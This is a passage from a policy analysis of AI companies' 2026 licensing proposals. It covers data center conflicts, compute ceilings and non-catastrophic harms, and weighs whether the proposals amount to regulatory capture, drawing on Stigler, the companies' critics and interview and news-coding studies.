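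Companies have reason to prefer rules that begin at release, because a release is public and easy to identify, while the details of internal research are valuable to competitors. ARI's confidential filings would reduce the commercial risk, but a developer could still hide a model. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use first among its challenges, and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and better ways to detect large uses of computing power. Data center operators could help detect such uses, at least when the developer rents chips from them.

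### Cloud owners that also develop or fund models

Microsoft's 2023 plan would have made frontier developers depend on licensed data centers without giving them a right to use one. Microsoft compared its license to the rules for telephone networks. Those rules also require American telephone companies to connect with competitors' networks, but Microsoft proposed no similar duty for data centers.

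To help universities and nonprofits, for which the cost of computing is a serious obstacle, Microsoft supported a national computing resource for academic researchers and promised them more access to its own models. This would help outsiders study AI, but it would not protect a developer that competes with the company it rents computing power from.

The three companies' 2026 plans do not deal with this conflict, and neither does ARI. Amazon's reported part in the June dispute over Anthropic's models showed that the conflict is real. Amazon may have behaved properly, but a developer whose supplier is also its investor has reason to worry about what that supplier learns and whom it tells. A law could require operators to offer computing power to rivals on equal terms, and to keep employees who see a customer's training runs away from teams that build competing models. A data center license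 would make this a safety matter, even if the companies regard it as one for competition authorities, because a developer refused space at licensed sites could not operate legally without building its own.

A similar conflict can arise inside the regulator. OpenAI wants CAISI to bring in experienced AI researchers for temporary jobs. Khan thinks some movement between the labs and the government is almost unavoidable, but notes that OpenAI proposes no cooling-off periods or rules to keep these researchers out of decisions about their former employers. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate examiners regularly.

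### A ceiling on computing power

None of the five plans would limit the total computing power that a developer or the whole industry may use. Their compute thresholds determine who has to follow the rules, but a developer that complies can train models of any size.

*Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used to train AI models had been growing more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, a developer would go from Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to Google's of 10²⁶ in about 20 months:

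ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years

If the largest training run grew fourfold each year, it would be about 1,000 times its original size after five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Evaluators would then be judging models far beyond any they had tested, possibly under the same rules.

The companies want more computing power, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe the United States must stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI calls American leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy". A ceiling on computing power would also be hard to design, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips and a national limit would not bind other countries. ARI does not propose one either. Of the companies, OpenAI has come closest. In 2023 and again in November 2026, it showed interest in limits on capability, which would not restrict the amount of computing power.

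### Harms below the level of catastrophe

The new rules for frontier models in the three 2026 plans cover only catastrophic risks. Khan calls this the most consequential choice in OpenAI's blueprint, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, the subjects of most existing AI regulation. She considers the narrow focus defensible but also convenient for developers, since rules on these everyday harms impose continuing costs on anyone selling an AI product.

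The companies differ in what they would do about everyday harms. OpenAI and Anthropic would leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states. Google asks for more federal law on these harms than either company or ARI does. It wants Congress to make chatbots disclose that they are not human, ban chatbot features that encourage compulsive use by children, and require services to watermark AI-generated media. Gondwe still objects that Google, by sorting harms into two groups, helps decide which ones lawmakers treat as urgent.

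Large-scale manipulation falls between the two groups. In 2023 Altman cited the ability to manipulate what people believe as an example of a capability that should require a license. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint leaves it off its list of severe risks, and Anthropic and Google leave it off theirs. ARI includes it, especially influence campaigns by foreign governments. ARI's rules would require covered developers to test for this ability and decide in advance what to do if they found it.

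All five plans also omit any check on whether the product works, which drug regulators have assessed since 1962. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and given too little attention to effectiveness. A model that passed every test for biological and cyber risks could still give a hospital poor medical advice. Testing a general-purpose model for every possible use would be impossible, but a regulator could require evidence that it works for the uses its developer advertises.

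## Do the proposals protect the companies that made them?

When Sam Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate in May 2023, critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out its competitors. Anthropic has since faced the same charge. A rule can protect the companies that propose it by being strict enough to burden their rivals or too weak to burden the companies themselves. The record since 2023 contains more evidence of companies seeking weak rules than of companies using strict ones against rivals.

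### The theory of capture

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler rejected the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article.

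Stigler drew partly on Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones, according to ProMarket (2021). If a rule cost each of 100 million AI users $1 a year and the money were split equally among five companies, each company would gain $20 million a year. The companies could afford lobbyists to defend the rule, while few users would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $1.

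A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Conversable Economist (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which a regulation can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can pay for FDA-required trials more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

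*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a broader definition, under which a policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Lobbying for a good law is therefore not capture, even if the company profits from the law, but persuading a legislature to pass a uselessly weak one may be.

### How a license could favor its authors

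The simplest way is through fixed costs. Suppose a license costs every developer $10 million a year for staff, outside evaluators and paperwork.

| | Smaller lab | Larger lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly training budget | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of the budget | 20% | 1% |
| Budget left if the cost comes out of it | $40 million | $990 million |

The larger lab starts with 20 times as much money for training as the smaller one and ends with almost 25 times as much. If the larger lab has $20 billion in annual sales, it could recover the $10 million by taking enough business from weakened competitors to raise those sales by 0.05 percent, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. So a large company could rationally want such a rule. But the smaller lab's main disadvantage is still that it started with $950 million less.

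Assuming equal costs also makes some duties look more burdensome than they are. An annual report may cost both labs about the same, but testing costs grow with the number of models and security costs grow with the number of sites.

A license that required developers to monitor or withdraw their models after release would also protect companies that sell closed models, since open-weight developers could not comply. Keeping free competitors off the market could be worth a lot of money. Time reported that Meta's practice of letting anyone download its models had put competitors under financial pressure. However, people who worry about safety want the same conditions, so we cannot infer the motive from the conditions alone.

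Regulators' dependence on company expertise could influence any kind of rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know how little they understand will turn to those who understand more, and that the dominant technology companies have a stake in what they teach. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies was like arguing with the military over its own statistics, since the military knows more of them and can always produce others. At a hearing the staffer remembered, former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful expertise with points that served the company, and Congress could not easily have had the expertise without those points.

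A license for data centers, like the one Microsoft proposed, could make a cloud owner a gatekeeper. If some operators failed to qualify, the rest could charge more. In the earlier example of a month on 10,000 chips, a price increase from $2 to $2.50 per chip-hour would add about $3.5 million to a bill of $14 million. At the same rate of increase, a developer that spent $1 billion renting computing would pay another $250 million. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, higher prices would hurt large developers as well as small ones.

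OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on other companies' data centers, so they had a commercial reason to leave data center licenses out of their plans. But Google, which runs its own data centers, left the licenses out too.

### Objections from 2023 to 2025

BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) collected reactions the day after the hearing. Alex Ratner, a University of Washington professor and chief executive of the AI company Snorkel, called Altman's argument "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". He expected early regulation to preserve the largest companies' lead and slow research on drug discovery and fraud detection. Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, objected on constitutional grounds, comparing a license to write code with a license to speak.

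Florian Douetteau, who ran the software company Dataiku, supported licensing but warned that it would have to keep pace with innovation. He and Ratner both sold AI software to businesses and did not compete with OpenAI in building frontier models. They still disagreed about licensing, which shows how hard it is to predict a position from commercial interest alone.

IBM preferred regulating uses of AI to licensing models, on the view that a license would burden harmless products along with risky ones. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the hearing, wanted a law similar to the EU's AI Act. IBM had no leading frontier model and would have gained little from a license that favored companies that did. But its own proposal also had a downside for IBM, because rules on hiring or lending software would have applied to many of its customers.

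Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on June 10, 2023. They argued that a license would bind honest developers, but malicious ones would train models without it. Governments could try to catch them by watching data centers, but the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years.

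They gave Falcon as an example of a capable model that was already cheap. It was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest price they found, $1.44 per chip-hour. They concluded that a license would gain a few years at most, unless governments accepted ever more intrusive surveillance.

The two computer scientists also thought licensing could make AI less safe by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies. A flaw in one model would affect thousands of products built on it. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, it might reject the same person at all of them. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say, and might influence users' opinions. The companies could also dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

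These arguments are in some tension, because licensed companies do not have much of a monopoly if anyone can train a powerful model without a license. Both can still be partly true, since licensing could restrict a start-up that has to obey the law to sell to banks without stopping a criminal who ignores it. The argument from falling costs also applies better to last year's models than to this year's. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the scale now associated with leading models, would cost about $1.4 billion, and very few organizations could do that in secret.

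Guha and colleagues were less absolute in their law review article, published in final form in December 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of that work, licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards that could take years to establish. Licensing might also burden less-resourced developers, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market. But many of these concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing too, so they would remain if audits replaced licenses, as most of the 2026 plans propose.

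Meta's position matched its business interests more closely. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 of trying to capture regulation. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a small number of companies from controlling it. A license with strict conditions on downloads would have damaged Meta's strategy. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, citing LeCun's as an example. LeCun may still be right, but his accusation needs the same scrutiny as Altman's proposal.

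*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a risk that most critics overlooked, which is that organizations outside the AI industry could capture the regulator. Schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies could all lose business to AI, and they could press a central agency to hold it back. Licensing would then harm the AI companies that had asked for it.

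### Cohere, Meta and David Sacks in 2026

The developers' new plans drew a second round of objections. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of AI safety, The Canadian Press reported in September (*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026).

Cohere sells AI to customers who want to avoid depending on American suppliers. After the Commerce Department's June letter made Anthropic withdraw two models, Cohere received a "huge number" of inquiries, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, said that nobody can build on technology that another country may shut off. Cohere profits from distrust of Silicon Valley, but those customers' concern was real, because they had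 just lost access to a model after a decision in Washington.

Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control superintelligence, and he wants to give it to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if both sides had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where widely available AI would help people find and repair flaws.

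The comparison fits lawyers and software better than it fits biology. A defender can patch a program within hours, but a vaccine takes longer and has to reach people before it protects them. Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He would change course if harmful cases began to appear, whereas a license is meant to prevent the first one.

He also opposes delays before release, writing that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy innovations within months. The speed of copying supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a license gains limited time. Because even a short lead is so valuable, a mandatory review could also hurt a leading developer considerably, which makes it harder to see such reviews as favoring the leaders.

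Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that supports open models, called the essay "ultimately self-serving". It suspected that Meta would do what Google did with the Android phone system, using free software to win the market and then adding parts it controlled. Meta has also not followed its principles consistently. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (Fortune, 2025). A year later he promised to "resume" releasing some open models soon.

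David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser, has attacked Anthropic's plans most directly. In September he argued that product liability should keep AI developers in check, without an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for something in return. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

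When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

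Sacks's argument is the fixed-cost version of Stigler's theory. Venture capitalists invest in the smaller companies he wants to protect, so he also has an interest in the outcome. His preferred alternative might not help those companies much, because a start-up may find it harder than a large company to survive one serious lawsuit.

### How well the companies can answer

The companies' best reply is that their thresholds exempt small firms. How well the thresholds do this depends on what they measure. The table applies the same $10 million cost to the smallest developer each rule could cover, using the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier.

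| Rule | Smallest developer covered | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP and no other test | One training run costing about $14 million | About 70% of the run |
| Anthropic's June framework, revenue test | $500 million in yearly AI revenue | 2% of that revenue |
| Anthropic's June framework, spending test | $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | 1% of that spending |
| Google's FARO, at 10²⁶ FLOP | One training run costing about $140 million | About 7% of the run |
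| ARI's blueprint | $100 million spent on training in the past year | 10% of that spending |

Sacks's criticism is strong against a rule like the one in the first row but weak against Anthropic's June framework, whose financial tests would exempt almost every start-up. His word "eventually" still has some force, because growth and inflation would bring more companies over the dollar limits unless the yearly review raised those limits.

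Exempting small companies reduces safety. In 2023, Brookings criticized Altman's proposal for the opposite reason to Sacks, arguing that a license limited to the largest models would be especially inadequate.

The companies can also point out that the rules would bind them. Microsoft would have needed licenses for its own data centers, and Anthropic proposed fines that grow with global revenue. An agency able to block frontier model releases would mostly affect frontier developers.

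This is a good answer for Altman's 2023 license and Microsoft's, but a weaker one for duties the companies already perform. The same former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require its existing practices, so that it avoids new spending while competitors have to operate "at that level". The leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models. A law that required them to keep doing so would cost them little and might cost a newcomer much more. But if the existing practices are good, the public would benefit if everyone adopted them.

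Finally, a license that would prevent a catastrophe without undue burden would still be a good idea even if OpenAI profited from it. The companies' motives matter more where a plan leaves them decisions to make later, such as which benchmark defines a dangerous model or how many seats the industry gets on a regulator's board, because a company could then serve its own interests without any change to the law.

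### What the studies found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly Americans, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They spoke anonymously about which outcomes would count as capture and how companies tried to influence policy.

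In most interviews, the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it explained much. One thought that AI companies had not succeeded commercially and so did not yet want a regulatory moat. Another said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy at the time.

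The interviews support the second way of protecting a company more than the first. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academia in 10 and control of information in nine. Agenda-setting includes persuading officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or steering them toward the risks a company prefers to discuss. The study also cites figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

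The sample was small, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of influence mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have affected their answers. They could only give impressions, because there was no law whose effects they could measure. One of their reasons no longer holds, because leading AI companies now earn billions of dollars a year and have a market position to defend.

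In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common arguments in these articles were all for fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it conflicts with the national interest.

That finding agrees with the interviews, but it cannot show how often capture occurs, which the study did not set out to measure. News articles overrepresent conflict, and some of the behavior the researchers counted, such as disputed interpretations of copyright law, is far from what Stigler described. The researchers call the situation an emergency, but that conclusion depends more on their reading of the examples than on the count of 249.

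Neither study measured whether licensing frontier models reduces competition, and no government has issued such licenses for long enough for anyone to measure this. The drug and banking examples suggest it might, but they do not show how large the effect would be in an industry where the cost of chips already excludes almost everyone.

### What each motive predicts

A company might propose licensing to burden its rivals, to get light rules for itself, or because it is sincerely worried about safety. Each motive should lead it to act differently when a choice would cost it money. The table compares these predictions with what the companies have done.

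| Choice | To burden rivals | To keep its own rules light | From concern about safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict bill appears | Support it | Oppose or weaken it | Support it or ask for repairs | Microsoft backed the Senate outline; OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047; Anthropic asked for changes, then cautiously favored it |
| Who must comply | Include small rivals | Include as few companies as possible | Include anyone with a dangerous model | Most plans cover only the largest developers |
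| Open-weight models | Restrict them broadly | No clear prediction | Restrict dangerous ones | Many large companies endorsed open models in 2026; Anthropic did not |
| Power to block its own models | Accept it if rivals face it too | Reject it | Accept it | OpenAI and Google left it out in June 2026; Anthropic suggested it, then drafted a weaker version |
| State laws | Keep those that burden rivals | Replace them with something weaker | Keep them until a stronger law exists | OpenAI asked for preemption; Anthropic set conditions that its draft bill did not meet |
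| Before any law exists | Avoid costs | Avoid costs | Accept some costs alone | Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period |

The rows on open models and small companies are the strongest evidence against the theory that the companies want to burden rivals. In July 2026 many of the largest AI companies signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open-weight models. Anthropic was the exception, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google also joined a July statement endorsing such models. A company trying to outlaw its free competitors would not normally praise them in public, but signing a letter takes little effort and does not rule out supporting a restrictive law later.

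Anthropic's absence could reflect commercial interest or concern about safety. It sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared, but it has also warned more than its competitors about models that can't be withdrawn once released. Its thresholds make the commercial explanation less likely, because they would not apply to many smaller open-weight developers.

OpenAI's record fits the wish for light rules best. It asked for a license when no bill existed and for voluntary cooperation when the government was ready to offer that. Each change in its position made the rules easier for OpenAI to live with, though it may have sincerely concluded that a license would do more harm than good. Birhane and colleagues name Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the founders of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". The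 fund is compatible with the capability limits that he and Altman proposed in November 2026 only if the policies it promotes include such limits.

Microsoft's 2023 plan is the hardest to classify. The company's support for the Senate outline fits both sincere concern and a wish to burden rivals, since a license could have strengthened its cloud business. Its request in Brussels to remove independent experts from the AI Act fits a wish for light rules. Microsoft's officials may have had different aims in Washington and Brussels, or may have been responding to the text proposed in each place.

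Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12, even if it reduced growth. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Leaders that slowed down alone would lose ground to weaker competitors, but if every company had to slow down, each could keep its place and spend less on the race. Most of the proposals are for limits on all companies, which a company could support out of either worry or self-interest.

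Anthropic has accepted some disadvantages without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Lifland estimates that its training delay would hardly slow AI progress, so the delay is modest evidence of sincerity. It is still stronger evidence than a signature on a letter, because the company gave up time that its competitors could use.
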